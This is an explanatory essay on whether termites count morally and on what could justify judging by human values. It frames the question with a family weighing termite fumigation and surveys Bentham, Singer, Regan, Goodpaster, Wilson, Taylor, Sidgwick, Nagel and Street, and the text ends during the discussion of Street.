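# Do termites count morally, and what could justify putting human values first?

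## What is being asked about termites and about human values

Whether insects matter morally is an old question in religion and a fairly recent one in academic philosophy. Jain and Buddhist monks have long been taught to take care not to kill insects, even by accident. Western philosophers came to the subject mainly through larger animals, and have considered creatures as unlike humans as termites in detail only in recent decades. A second question is what justifies judging the matter by human values, since people who argue about termites start from what humans care about, and a termite, if it cares about anything, cares about something else.

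### A house with termites

Suppose a family in Los Angeles finds small six-sided pellets on a windowsill, the droppings of western drywood termites, which nest inside dry timber and seldom come out. According to UC IPM's *Drywood Termites* (2014), a guide from the University of California's pest-management programme, most colonies have fewer than 1,000 insects. The colony in this house has about a thousand, which is large by that measure, and there may be other colonies behind the plaster that no inspector can find.

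When termites have spread to places nobody can reach, contractors often gas the whole building. In *Fumigant Use in California and an Assessment of Available Alternatives*, Rust and Parra (2025) describe how a crew covers the house with tarpaulins, releases sulfuryl fluoride, waits about 24 hours and ventilates until no more than one part per million remains. The gas has no smell, so the crew must add a second chemical as a warning. Contractors fumigated 78,834 buildings in California in 2023, most of them for drywood termites. According to UC IPM, the termites die within several days. The family, its pets and its houseplants have to leave the house for several days.

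Contractors can also heat all the wood in the house to 120°F for at least 33 minutes, which costs about twice as much as gas and carries some risk of damaging vinyl floors and Formica cabinets. They can inject insecticide into individual boards, which works only if they find the infested ones. Or the family can leave the termites alone and pay for repairs as needed. Every option except the last aims to kill the termites. Rust and Parra compare the alternatives by effectiveness, cost, availability, human health and environmental harm, with no separate heading for the effects on the termites.

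Suppose the family disagrees. The daughter says the gas may make the termites suffer, and that this is a reason not to use it. Her father doubts that insects can suffer, and adds that even if they can, their suffering matters much less than a sound roof. An aunt thinks both are deciding by what humans care about without justifying it, and she asks why that is the right standard when termites are affected too.

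The daughter and her father disagree about whether a termite counts morally and, if it does, how much. The aunt asks by whose values anyone should settle either point. People easily treat these three questions as one, partly because a household with an infestation has to answer them all at once. *Killing the ants*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes a real household that put off acting for weeks while ants spread from an upstairs bathroom to the kitchen drawers and the beds. The residents were reluctant to kill the ants, and the most effective method was to poison the whole colony.

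### Whether a termite counts

In the daughter's sense, a being counts if its interests matter morally for its own sake. Philosophers call such a being a *moral patient* and say that it has moral status. Many reasons for leaving termites alone are not for the termites' sake. A family might cancel the fumigation just because sulfuryl fluoride is poisonous to people, or because it is a greenhouse gas. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, Immanuel Kant's objection to animal cruelty was similarly indirect. He objected for the sake of humans, because people who are cruel to animals may become cruel to other people.

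A *moral agent* is a being that can recognise moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for whether it acts on them. Nobody considers termites moral agents or blames them for eating a rafter, but they may still be moral patients. A newborn baby cannot recognise moral reasons either, yet nearly everyone thinks it matters what happens to the baby. Some writers use "moral patient" only for beings that are not agents, but in the more common use an ordinary adult is both.

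Philosophers also disagree about what follows if a being counts morally. Utilitarians judge acts by the total welfare they produce, so they add a termite's pleasures and pains (if it has any) to everyone else's, and the family's gains may outweigh them. Others hold that moral status gives people reasons to treat a being in certain ways, and that these reasons come before any such sum and can conflict with it. On this view, a person who disregards those reasons without justification wrongs the being itself. The family could then owe the termites something even if killing them has the best results overall.

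Much of the argument about termites depends on whether they have *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. An animal's nerves can detect an injury and set off a response, which biologists call nociception, without the animal feeling anything. A person's hand, for example, can jerk back from a hot pan before the burn starts to hurt. Similarly, if a termite turns away from heat, its nervous system has detected the heat, but the termite may or may not feel it as unpleasant.

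Many philosophers think that sentience makes a being a moral patient. Some require more, such as the ability to reason, while others think being alive is enough, in which case a termite counts even if it feels nothing. Sentience and reasoning both come in degrees. As *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out, a theory has to justify how much of the property is enough as well as which property it is. Termites in a nest also depend on one another so heavily that the colony, rather than the single termite, might be the better candidate for moral status.

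### How much it counts

*Moral weight* is how much a being's interests count compared with similar interests of a human. Suppose a termite could feel a pain exactly as bad as a pinprick is for a child. If the termite's moral weight is one, the two pains count the same. If its weight is one-tenth, ten such termite pains count as much as one pinprick to the child.

The word "like" matters here, because a being can have less at stake without having a lower weight. The father might think that a termite's pain counts for less than an equal human pain. He might think instead that no termite could ever have a pain as bad as the ones humans have, or that a termite loses little by dying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring a being's status from the strength of the reasons for helping it. Its example comes from Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer, who hold on quite different grounds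 that death is not very bad for most animals. If they are right, there is much more reason to save an ordinary adult human from death than to save a rabbit. That alone does not show that the rabbit has a lower status, since the human would also lose far more. (McMahan does think that the rabbit's status is lower, but he has other arguments for it.)

Philosophers who think that moral status comes in degrees call the highest degree full moral status. Others may not kill a being with full moral status even to save several beings of the same standing, except perhaps in extreme circumstances. Some writers add that there is a strong reason to share things fairly among such beings, whereas a farmer need not worry about fairness when dividing feed between cows and chickens. Someone could grant termites some moral status and still deny them all of these protections. Kant and Tom Regan, a twentieth-century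 defender of animal rights, reject degrees and hold that there is only one moral status.

### By whose values

Giving weight to a being's welfare is different from adopting its values. Welfare is how well a being's life goes for it, while its values are what it cares about. A nurse can work hard to relieve the pain of a patient whose politics she detests, and two collectors can want the same stamps without caring about each other's welfare. Termites probably have no values, but if they do, these presumably concern wood and the nest. The family could choose the method that hurts termites least, or even move out for their sake, without adopting any such values.

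Human values and human welfare are also distinct. *Human values* are what humans care about, including what they would care about after reflection, and people care about much besides human welfare. Some care about whales or old forests, and a few care about insects. The daughter speaks up for the termites out of compassion, which is a human value. So a person can judge everything by human values and still conclude that human welfare should sometimes give way. "Putting human values first" means using those values as the standard for decisions, and "putting humans first" is one possible decision a person could reach by that standard.

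The aunt's question also invites a confusion about what giving up the human measure would involve. When people say that the universe, or a stranger to our planet, would be "indifferent to humanity", they may mean either of two things. An *impartial standpoint* gives no being extra weight for being human, but it may still count humans. A judge who took up that standpoint would consider the family's home and savings along with whatever the termites had at stake. She might well approve the fumigation, for instance because she thought that termites feel nothing. An *indifferent agent* is one to which human welfare does not matter at all. Termites are a rough example, if they are agents at all, since they go on eating the rafters whatever happens to the people underneath. Because an impartial standpoint can count human welfare, an argument for impartiality does not support disregarding that welfare,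 and insisting that it must count for something is not an objection to impartiality.

Some reasons hold for everyone, while others depend on who one is. A mother has a reason to save her own child that a passing stranger does not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the difference with a phone call that would make a friend happy. If the reason to call is that it would make someone happy, the friendship is incidental, and a stranger who would enjoy the call as much would give the caller just as much reason. If the reason is that it would make the caller's own friend happy, different people have reason to make different calls. Philosophers call reasons of the first sort *agent-neutral* and reasons of the second sort *agent-relative*, terms that Derek Parfit introduced in 1984 for a distinction Thomas Nagel had drawn in 1970. The reasons that come with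 moral status hold for every moral agent, including an intelligent Martian. A parent therefore has two reasons not to kill her child, one that everybody shares and one that comes from being its parent. If humans have a reason to favour other humans as their own kind, it is agent-relative, like the parent's second reason. A Martian would not share it, though he might have a matching reason to favour Martians.

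A further dispute concerns where value comes from. *Moral realists* hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If needless suffering is bad, it would still be bad if everyone, human or not, approved of it. *Anti-realists* hold that things are good or bad only in relation to what some being cares about, or would care about after reflection. A realist can agree that there would be no pain without minds to feel it, but she denies that pain is bad only because somebody disapproves of it. She would take the aunt to be asking whether human values match a truth independent of them, while an anti-realist, who thinks there is no such truth, would take the question to be whether humans have any reason, given what they already care about, to look beyond themselves.

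### Which answers fit together

The answers to these questions only partly constrain one another. If a termite does not count morally, it has no moral weight to assess. If it does count, its weight can be anything above zero, except on the view that there is only one moral status, which gives any termite that counts the same standing as a person. The choice of standard leaves most of these questions open.

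| View of termites | Does a termite count? | How much? | Compatible with human values as the standard? | Compatible with an impartial standpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentient beings count, and termites feel nothing | No | Does not arise | Yes | Yes |
| Equal pains count equally, and termites feel pain | Yes | As much as a human, for like pains | Yes | Yes |
| Simpler minds have less weight | Yes | Less | Yes | Yes |
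| Termites have less weight because they are not human | Yes | Less | Yes | No |

The last row describes what critics call speciesism, the only view in the table that an impartial standpoint excludes. Human values exclude none of the four views in advance, because people hold all of them and might still disagree after reflection. A standard built from whatever termites pursue would not settle the matter in favour of individual termites either, because it might rank the colony above every termite in it.

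Agent-relative reasons allow another combination, in which the father accepts that a termite's pain counts exactly as much as an equal human pain but still holds that he may protect his own household first. Realism is also compatible with every row. A realist can think it is simply true that only humans matter, and someone who thinks all value comes from valuers can care about termites for their own sake.

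## Equal consideration for animals, from Bentham to Regan (1789 to 1983)

Western philosophers who left animals out of morality usually cited animals' lack of reason or speech. Thomas Aquinas taught in the thirteenth century that animals, lacking reason, exist for human use. Four centuries later, René Descartes took their lack of speech as evidence that they had no reason. Jeremy Bentham, the English jurist who founded modern utilitarianism, disagreed with both approaches. In a 1789 footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he wrote that the question to ask about animals is "Can they suffer?" rather than whether they can reason or talk.

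The footnote contains two arguments. Bentham first observed that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a human baby of a day, a week or even a month, and communicates better. Anyone who excludes the horse from moral consideration because it lacks reason or speech would have to exclude the baby too. He then argued that it would make no difference if horses and dogs were less capable than babies, so his second argument doesn't depend on the comparison. A toothache hurts someone who can't do arithmetic as much as it hurts anyone else, and tormenting a creature is bad because it suffers, whether or not it can reason.

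Bentham argued that people made laws because they feared one another, and that lawmakers excluded animals because animals had no means of making them afraid. He compared the position of animals to that of slaves, whom the law in many places still treated much as English law treated animals. He said the French had already seen that black skin is no reason to abandon a human being to a tormentor, and that people might one day see that the number of a creature's legs, or its having a tail, is no reason either.

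Bentham did not conclude that people should stop killing animals. He thought that animals do not dread the future for years as humans do, and that a quick death at human hands is usually less painful than a natural one. He also approved of killing animals that "molest us" because, he argued, people are worse off if such animals live and the animals are no worse off dead. He would therefore have let the family in Los Angeles kill its termites, and objected only to tormenting them. If termites can suffer at all, the several days they take to die after a fumigation would have concerned him more than their deaths.

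Harrison (2009), in *Do Animals Feel Pain?*, finds it curious that philosophers have treated Bentham's question, "Can they suffer?", as merely rhetorical. Whether termites can suffer is an open question, though few people doubt that horses can.

### Speciesism

Richard Ryder, a psychologist working in Oxford, invented the word "speciesism" in 1970 for a privately printed leaflet against experiments on animals. Such experiments used about five million animals a year in Britain at the time. Ryder wrote that scientists since Darwin had agreed that no "magical" difference separates humans from other animals, and asked why, then, people made an almost total moral distinction between them. He argued that if all organisms are on one physical continuum, they should also be on one moral continuum.

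This argument is too quick, because things on a continuum can still differ, as day and night do. The physical continuum also includes moss and bacteria, which Ryder had no wish to protect from experiments, so he needed to say which property matters morally. He does so in a later work, *Speciesism and Painism*. Ryder (2023) holds that only the capacity for pain matters, with "pain" covering every kind of suffering from a burn to boredom, and that a given amount of pain matters equally in a dog and in a human.

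Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, was a graduate student at Oxford in the same years. Stoop writes in *Peter Singer and Fifty Years of Animal Liberation* that Singer's interest began at a college lunch in 1970, when a fellow student heard that the spaghetti sauce contained meat and took a salad instead. Singer published an essay called "Animal Liberation" in 1973 and a book of the same name in 1975. He adopted Ryder's word and gave it the argument it had lacked, which has four steps.

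1. Equality among humans is a rule about how to treat people, and does not depend on their having equal abilities. People differ in strength, intelligence and moral capacity, and a scientist might one day find that some of these differences follow sex or race. Singer does not want the case against racism to depend on what the scientist finds. The principle of equality, as Singer puts it in *All Animals Are Equal*, is "a prescription of how we should treat human beings".
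2. The rule is *equal consideration of interests*: like interests count alike, whoever has them. A headache matters as much in a slow person as in a clever one. Singer traces the idea to a maxim of Bentham's, that each is to count for one and none for more than one.
3. Only a sentient being has interests. A boy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against the stone's interests, because nothing he does to it can make it better or worse off. A mouse has an interest in avoiding the kick, because the kick would hurt.
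4. Species is no better a place to stop than race. Racists give more weight to the interests of their own race when these clash with the interests of another. Someone who discounts a pig's pain because the pig is not human does the same with species.

If all four steps hold, people should give a pig's pain as much weight as a similar pain in a human. Singer calls the refusal to do so speciesism, by which he means a prejudice. (Other writers use the word neutrally for any difference in weight based on species, whether or not it is justified.) Looking back on his essay thirty years later in The New York Review of Books, Singer added that humans may well be superior to animals in reasoning, but this is not enough to justify the line people draw between them.

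### What equal consideration requires

Giving interests equal consideration can mean treating individuals differently. Singer points out that concern for a child's welfare might require teaching the child to read, while concern for a pig's might require no more than food, room to run and the company of other pigs. Not teaching the pig to read does it no wrong, because it has no interest in learning.

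The same act can also do different amounts of harm. A slap that makes a baby scream may hardly bother a horse, whose skin is thicker. Singer says that if it is wrong to slap the baby, it is also wrong to hit the horse hard enough to hurt it as much, perhaps with a heavy stick. Mental differences also affect how much harm an act does. If scientists kidnapped adults from public parks for painful experiments, everyone who walked in a park would be afraid, an extra harm that experiments on animals do not cause. But animals can also suffer more because they understand less. A soldier can tell a prisoner of war that he will not be harmed if he submits, but nobody can explain this to a wild animal in a net, which may be as terrified as if its captor meant to kill it.

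The argument also leaves open whether all lives are equally valuable. Singer thinks death is not very bad for most animals, because a being that is aware of itself and plans for the future usually loses more by dying than one that does neither. He does not consider this speciesist, as long as the same test applies to humans.

Because Singer is a utilitarian, he adds pains together. Suppose each of the thousand termites in the house suffered a hundredth as much from the gas as a person does from a bad burn. The total would equal ten bad burns, which the family would have to weigh against the cost and worry of a failing roof. Ryder rejects such sums. He argues that nobody experiences the total, so we should consider how much the worst-off individual suffers, and a million slight pains matter less than one agony. For him, the colony's suffering would amount to a hundredth of a bad burn, however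 many termites the gas killed. He would not let the family cause even that much just for pleasure, but he thinks a slight, brief pain may be justified if it spares someone else a severe one.

Equal consideration can therefore lead to different decisions about a house full of termites, but it always rules out giving their pain less weight, or none, just because they are termites.

### The species-overlap argument

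Someone could accept Singer's first two steps and stop there, since the rule in them is about humans. Singer responds by asking what about humans justifies limiting the rule to them. The reply that humans can do something animals cannot is open to the *species-overlap argument*, also called the argument from marginal cases. Bentham's remark about the baby is a version of this argument, and the historian of philosophy Daniel Dombrowski traces it back to Porphyry, who wrote against eating animals in the third century.

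If only beings with language count fully, and having language means being able to form sentences about absent or past things, then termites and pigs do not count fully. Neither do newborn babies, people with very severe brain damage or some people in the last stages of dementia. A scientist who may run a painful experiment on a pig because it lacks language may then run it on these people too, which almost nobody accepts.

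The defender of language might then lower the standard and say that any being able to convey information to others has language. A crying baby would qualify, but so would a dog and a honeybee, which dances to direct other bees to flowers. Termites would too, since soldiers of many species bang their heads against the wood to alarm the nest. Wherever the defender sets the standard, it leaves out some humans or lets in some animals. Singer claims that the same will happen with reasoning, self-awareness or the ability to make agreements.

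The reply that babies will learn to speak doesn't help much, because some children never will. Another reply, that harming such a child would distress its parents, is true but makes the harm wrong for the parents' sake. Most people think it would be just as wrong to hurt an orphan whom nobody loved.

But the argument has no force against someone who says that being human matters in itself, or that what counts is the capacity normal for a being's kind. All humans belong to a kind that normally speaks, and pigs do not. Bernard Williams later defended a preference for humans as such, and other philosophers have appealed to what is normal for the species. Singer has to rely on the comparison with race in his fourth step to answer them.

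Someone could also accept the argument and draw the opposite conclusion, because it shows only that the belief that all humans count conflicts with the belief that no animals do. Singer expects people to give up the second belief. Raymond Frey, a utilitarian critic of animal rights, was willing to give up part of the first. He conceded in the 1980s that if experiments on animals are justified, experiments on some severely disabled humans might be too. Few have followed him. Many people object even to the comparison, and to the name "marginal cases", because it seems to put disabled people at the edge of humanity.

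The species-overlap argument is weaker for termites than for pigs. A pig matches some humans in memory, problem-solving and the ability to recognise others, and it obviously feels pain. Apart from being alive and passing on simple signals, a termite might share only sentience with all the humans in these examples, and nobody knows whether termites are sentient. If they feel nothing, the father could accept every step of the argument and still deny them moral consideration.

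### Singer's line among the invertebrates

Singer draws his line at sentience, and which animals are sentient depends on the evidence. In 1975 he put the line somewhere between a shrimp and an oyster. In the second edition, in 1990, he was less sure about oysters. He wrote that nobody could be confident whether they felt pain, and that since it is easy to avoid eating them, it was better to do so. He has since returned to his earlier view. In The Tyee's *Peter Singer Interview* (2023), he said there was good evidence of pain in some invertebrates, such as octopuses, crabs and lobsters, but that oysters were very unlikely to feel any. Stoop reports that he still upholds the 1975 line and occasionally eats an oyster.

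A line between shrimps and oysters does not settle where termites fall. Insects are more closely related to shrimps than to oysters, which suggests that they fall on the shrimp's side, but relatives can differ in what they feel. Singer (2016) took up the question in *How insects could be more conscious than we realize*, after caterpillars ate one of his arugula plants down to the stalks and then starved. He concluded from recent work on insect brains that the caterpillars might have been conscious enough to suffer. He urged readers to admire Jain monks, who sweep ants from their paths, for "carrying compassion to its logical conclusion". But he did not want a campaign for insect rights, because he thought that too little was known about what insects experience, that the world was far from ready to take such a campaign seriously, and that people should first finish extending serious consideration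 to vertebrates.

Two of these reasons are about tactics and the third is about ignorance, so none implies that an insect's pain would count for less. By 2023, the revised edition of Singer's book suggested that some insects may have some sentience, according to The Conversation's *Peter Singer's fresh take on Animal Liberation*. The principle has not changed since 1975, but the range of animals it is likely to cover has grown.

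Consciousness alone would not be enough for Singer. The philosopher Andy Lamey, responding to the same research on insect brains, asks whether a creature that is conscious but cannot feel pain has moral standing. A termite might consciously see light and smell wood without any of this feeling good or bad. By Singer's test, it would then have no interests, because nothing could make its life feel better or worse.

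### Whether being alive is enough

In 1978 the American philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster challenged Singer's third step. In *On Being Morally Considerable*, he argued that being alive is the only plausible and non-arbitrary condition for moral consideration. If he is right, a termite counts whether or not it feels anything, and so do trees and moss.

Calling a termite "considerable", in Goodpaster's sense, means that it counts morally, without specifying how much. The termite need not have rights, and its good need not outweigh a family's wish for a sound roof. Without this limit, no one could live by the view, since people cannot eat without destroying living things. Goodpaster accepted that people can act on only some of the consideration they owe, but thought the principle should still guide them where they have a choice.

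The main objection is that a plant can be damaged without minding. A gardener who cuts the roots of an oak harms it, because it grows badly afterwards, but the oak is not aware of this and does not want to grow any differently. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg had argued a few years earlier that a thing has interests only if it has wants or aims, however rudimentary. He thought that when people say a plant "needs" something, they mean that it must have that thing to serve some purpose of theirs, much as they say that a car needs oil.

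Goodpaster answered that plants have needs that do not depend on human purposes. An oak takes in water and sunlight, closes over its wounds and keeps itself alive whether or not anyone has a use for it, and these activities give it a good of its own. He also suggested that sentience evolved because it helps organisms notice and avoid threats to their lives. If pain exists to protect life, it seems odd to make pain the condition for counting morally and to treat the life it protects as irrelevant.

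The first half of this answer shows that an oak differs from a car and that people can make sense of acting for an oak's good. The biological half is weaker, because why a capacity evolved does not show how much it matters. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, but few parents would agree that love matters only as a means to that end. Even if an oak has a good of its own, Singer can ask why anyone should care about that good for the oak's sake when the oak does not experience how things go for it.

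Which beings have interests depends partly on what makes a life go well. Moore, a philosopher writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, points out that Singer's line at sentience fits the theory that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, which few specialists now hold. On an Aristotelian view, a being does well by developing the capacities of its kind, so many living things besides sentient animals have interests. Even a termite that felt nothing could do well or badly, for instance by digging well or by going hungry in a dry board. A theory that required more complex thought would exclude some animals that Singer includes.

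### Regan's rights

Tom Regan published *The Case for Animal Rights* in 1983. He agreed with Singer that people wrong animals on a vast scale, but thought Singer was wrong about why. Singer (1980) had explained that his references to animals' "rights" were a concession to popular rhetoric, and that he saw being a vegetarian as a means to an end. Cora Diamond, a critic, had remarked that such a vegetarian ought to be happy to eat a lamb just killed by a car. Singer saw nothing odd in that, since eating it would cause no suffering.

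Regan thought that a theory of this kind protects individuals only as long as harming them would not increase the total good. In one of his examples, a man murders a rich relative and gives part of the inheritance to a children's hospital. The children, their families and their friends might together gain more than the victim lost, yet nearly everyone thinks the murder wrong. Regan concluded that an individual is not a mere receptacle for pleasures and pains. He held that some individuals have "inherent value", that they all have it equally, and that nobody may therefore harm one of them merely because others would benefit more.

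Regan attributed inherent value to every *subject-of-a-life*. Such a being has beliefs and desires, perception, memory and a sense of its own future. It has an emotional life that includes pleasure and pain, acts to get what it wants and remains the same individual over time. Its life goes well or badly for it, regardless of its use to anyone else. Regan thought that normal mammals over a year old meet this description, as do several kinds of birds and possibly fish.

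A termite is probably not what Regan calls a subject-of-a-life. It perceives things and acts, and it may remember a little, but there is no good reason to think that it has a sense of its own future or an emotional life. The capacity to feel pain would be enough for it to count morally on Singer's view, but would not make it a subject-of-a-life.

Regan's standard was harder to meet, but it gave stronger protection to those who met it. If termites were subjects-of-a-life, the family could not justify the gas by showing that they gained more than the termites lost. Regan accepted that rights sometimes conflict and that death harms a normal human more than it harms an animal. If a lifeboat holding four people and a dog will sink unless one of them goes overboard, he thought it should be the dog, even if a million dogs had to go. But this rule applied only when somebody would otherwise suffer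 a greater harm, and a family that has to pay for repairs or move house is not obviously in that position.

Regan held that being a subject-of-a-life is sufficient for having inherent value, but he left open whether something else might be sufficient too. The daughter therefore cannot use his theory to argue that termites have rights, and her father cannot use it to prove that they have none.

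## Termite morality and the search for a neutral standard (1871 to 2012)

Bentham, Singer and Regan disagreed about which beings morality protects, but all three reasoned from human judgements. The theory of evolution gave people a way to ask where those judgements come from, and whether an intelligent animal with a different ancestry would make different ones.

Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience if it became about as intelligent as a human. Social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, sympathise with them and help them. Hunger may overpower these instincts for a while, but it passes and is hard to recall vividly, while the social instincts persist. An animal with a good memory would therefore regret having kept eating while a companion was in danger, and would feel that it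 ought to have acted differently. Once the animals had language, they could tell one another how to behave for the good of the group.

Darwin thought that different animals, if they developed a moral sense, might differ about right and wrong just as they differ about what is beautiful. If people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a "sacred duty" to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

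The writer Frances Power Cobbe protested that human virtue would end if people generally accepted this theory. Darwin replied in a later edition that he hoped few people's belief in virtue depended on so little. Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, made a subtler objection. He felt sure that a superior bee would look for a milder way to limit the population. If he was right, intelligent animals might reason their way out of their instincts, and their moral views might grow closer. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had controlled their numbers by killing baby girls. But many societies have come to condemn the practice, so what people did at one time is poor evidence of what they would approve of after more thought.

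### Wilson's civilised termite

A century later, the Harvard entomologist Edward O. Wilson began his University of Michigan lecture *Comparative Social Theory* (1979) in the voice of a termite scholar. The scholar's ancestors had grown to ten kilograms, developed larger brains and learned to write in scent. Termite universities now taught the natural sciences, the social sciences and the "termitities", and termite philosophers could state moral duties precisely.

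The termites considered most of these duties self-evident and universal. A good termite loves darkness and the deep soil, lives for the colony and holds the caste system sacred. It is evil for a worker to reproduce, or for anyone to claim personal rights. Termites take pleasure in songs made of scent and in eating from one another's anuses after moulting. The sick joyfully give up their bodies as food, since "it is more blessed to be eaten than to eat". Wilson was exaggerating the habits of real termites, which have castes, feed one another from the anus and eat dead or injured nestmates.

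The termite scholars in the speech also disagreed about whether biology could explain their ethics. Some biologists had claimed that termite ethics merely reflected the peculiarities of termite evolution. Scholars in the termite humanities replied that the mind was beyond the reach of biology, and that nobody could derive what termites ought to do from facts about how they evolved. A few thought that upbringing could change termite ethics in almost any direction. The biologists answered that no upbringing would make termites behave like human beings. Wilson had been through a similar dispute after applying evolutionary biology to human society in the 1970s.

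He concluded that human nature and morality take up "only a tiny section in the space of all possible social and moral conditions". He said that sociologists study human societies so closely that the variety looks endless to them, while a zoologist who compares tens of thousands of social species sees human societies as a small cluster.

Wilson considered the possibility that he was wrong and that there is only one route to civilisation. To become clever enough, a species might have to communicate mainly by sight and sound, have a body large enough to carry a brain of ten billion neurons, and live in groups more like those of mammals than those of insects. All civilisations would then be roughly human-like, and he thought people might derive a universal ethics from studying them. He very much doubted this, and expected each intelligent species to have its own inborn moral tendencies. Nobody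 can settle the matter with only one civilisation to study. Even if all civilised beings agreed, their agreement might show only that they had similar bodies and brains, and a universal ethics would need more support than that.

Wilson thought people should still heed morality. He saw no guide outside human biology, so he took the moral tendencies of the species to be its ultimate guides, though people could encourage some and restrain others. Hostility to strangers, for example, may have helped hunter-gatherers but had become dangerous. He admitted that this is circular, because people have to use inborn motives to choose among their inborn motives. Someone who curbs her hostility to strangers out of sympathy is using one inherited motive to restrain another.

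### What follows if termites could have a morality

The termite's speech is fiction, and at most it shows that a morality very different from the human one is conceivable. A listener would need a further premise to conclude that no morality is correct, that human morality is correct and the termites' is not, or that the two share some principle.

Disagreement alone does not show that no morality is correct, just as termites believing the earth was flat would not show that it had no shape. To reach that conclusion, one must also claim that evolution and upbringing fully explain what each species believes, leaving no reason to suppose there are moral facts as well. It is also unclear how much would be lost if no morality were correct. Derek Parfit thought that without objective moral truths nobody would have any reason to prefer one action to another. In *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral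 Secrets*, the interviewer Walker put this to Singer, who answered that moral relativity doesn't necessarily lead to nihilism. Wilson, for example, denied that there was a universal guide but still expected people to live by human ones.

Someone who thinks that humans are right and termites are wrong needs a moral truth that doesn't depend on either species, and a reason to think that humans are better placed to know it. Humans can't just point out that their duties seem obvious to them, since termite duties seem just as obvious to termites. An anti-realist can also call termite cannibalism wrong, meaning that it violates standards she accepts on reflection. But a termite could condemn human burial in the same sense, and neither would have shown that the other was mistaken.

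A principle that humans and termites happen to share would still need some support that didn't come from the instincts of either. Both presumably approve of feeding the young, but only because species that don't feed helpless young die out. A principle with such support could still lead to different duties in different circumstances. If light distresses termites, keeping the nest dark is a kindness, and a human who believes in relieving distress can agree. Eating the dying may also be harmless if they welcome it. The ban on workers reproducing is harder to defend this way, because it might frustrate a worker who wanted young of her own.

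### Judging other species by human standards

In the 1980s the American philosopher Paul Taylor attacked the idea that humans are superior to other living things. People who believe it usually cite reason, art or free choice. Taylor asked why a cheetah's greater speed, an eagle's sharper sight or a monkey's better climbing are not marks of superiority. If the answer is that reasoning is more valuable than speed, he wanted to know from whose point of view. Humans need reason to live well as humans, but a cheetah has no use for mathematics, so anyone who ranks the cheetah lower for lacking it is applying a standard that comes from the human good.

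Taylor also rejected the claim that humans are morally superior. Only a moral agent can be morally good or bad, he argued, so it makes no sense to call a termite morally inferior. He concluded that people who give up the belief in human superiority have every reason to regard all living things as having equal worth, because each has a good of its own. Like Goodpaster, he would count a termite even if it felt nothing, but he went further and gave it the same moral standing as a human.

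The usual reply is that a judge must use some standard. Humans also devised and apply Taylor's principle of equal worth, so if human origin were enough to discredit a standard, it would discredit his too. Taylor could answer that he objects to bias rather than origin. A standard that rewards exactly what is useful to humans favours the people who chose it, unlike a principle of equal worth.

This answer is fair, but if nobody has a neutral scale for ranking humans against termites, nobody can use one to show that they are equal. Taylor's argument removes one reason for putting humans first, but he still needs a separate reason for treating all living things as equals.

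### The point of view of the universe

Sidgwick, who had defended the superior bee, looked for moral principles that any careful thinker would find self-evident. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he proposed that one individual's good matters no more than any other's "from the point of view of the universe", unless more good is at stake. The phrase describes the impartial standpoint of a person who ignores whose good it is. (Bernard Williams later rejected the idea of such a cosmic standpoint.) Sidgwick counted every being that can feel pleasure or pain, so his principle covers termites if they are sentient.

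The principle became known as universal benevolence. Sidgwick also found a principle of prudence self-evident, by which people should aim at their own good over their whole lives. As The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Point of View of the Universe* explains, the two are bound to conflict sometimes. A woman who gave up her life to save five strangers would do more good overall but might lose everything herself. Sidgwick never found a satisfactory way to show that reason favours one principle over the other, and he called this problem the "dualism of practical reason".

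Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), asked how far people can step back from their own perspective and still find reasons to act. To step back, a person pictures herself as just one of the people in the world and asks whether what looked like a reason from the inside still looks like one. Nagel thought that severe pain passes this test. A man with a terrible headache does not think it bad only because it is his, and anyone who can relieve it has a reason to do so. Many other reasons do not survive in the same form. If he badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, he has a reason to train, but strangers have little reason to help him. His reason is agent-relative, though Nagel did not consider it an illusion.

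If someone steps back so far that she ignores how things feel or matter to anybody, nothing will seem to matter at all. Nagel did not accept this as proof that nothing matters. The world contains beings with points of view, and a description of it is incomplete if it leaves out how awful a headache is for the person who has it.

Nagel also described a spider that lived for months in a urinal at Princeton and seemed to struggle to avoid drowning whenever somebody used it. At the end of term he lifted it out with a paper towel and put it on the floor, where it stayed still and soon died. Nagel cared about what was good for the spider, but he had to guess what that was. Anyone who tried to be impartial between a family and its termites would have the same difficulty.

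### Street's dilemma

Sidgwick and Nagel both thought that people who stepped back from their own point of view could discover something true. Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, argues that evolution makes this hard to believe. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) addresses realists about every kind of value, moral or not.

Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. Animals that were drawn to danger or attacked their own young left few descendants. As an evolutionary biologist would expect, most people today think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Street thinks selection shaped simpler urges rather than these judgements themselves. Chimpanzees seem to share some of those urges, and in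 humans culture and reflection then built on them. If humans had evolved more like social insects, she suggests, they might have felt a powerful urge to serve the community and seen their own survival as good only when it was useful to others. Their considered moral views would presumably have been different too.

The realist then has to say how this history is related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, Street says, people are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. They might reach the truth by luck, but most of their value judgements are probably wrong. The realist may reply that people can correct their judgements by reflecting on them. Street answers that people reflect by testing some of their value judgements against others, so if nearly all of them came from the same unreliable source, the corrections will be unreliable too.

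The alternative is that evolution's influence on our values is related to moral truth, because natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis, which has to compete with a simpler one. A mother who thinks she should feed her child will usually feed it, which makes the child more likely to survive. This explains why the belief spread, whether or not it is true. On this account, value judgements work rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, because both link a situation to a useful response.

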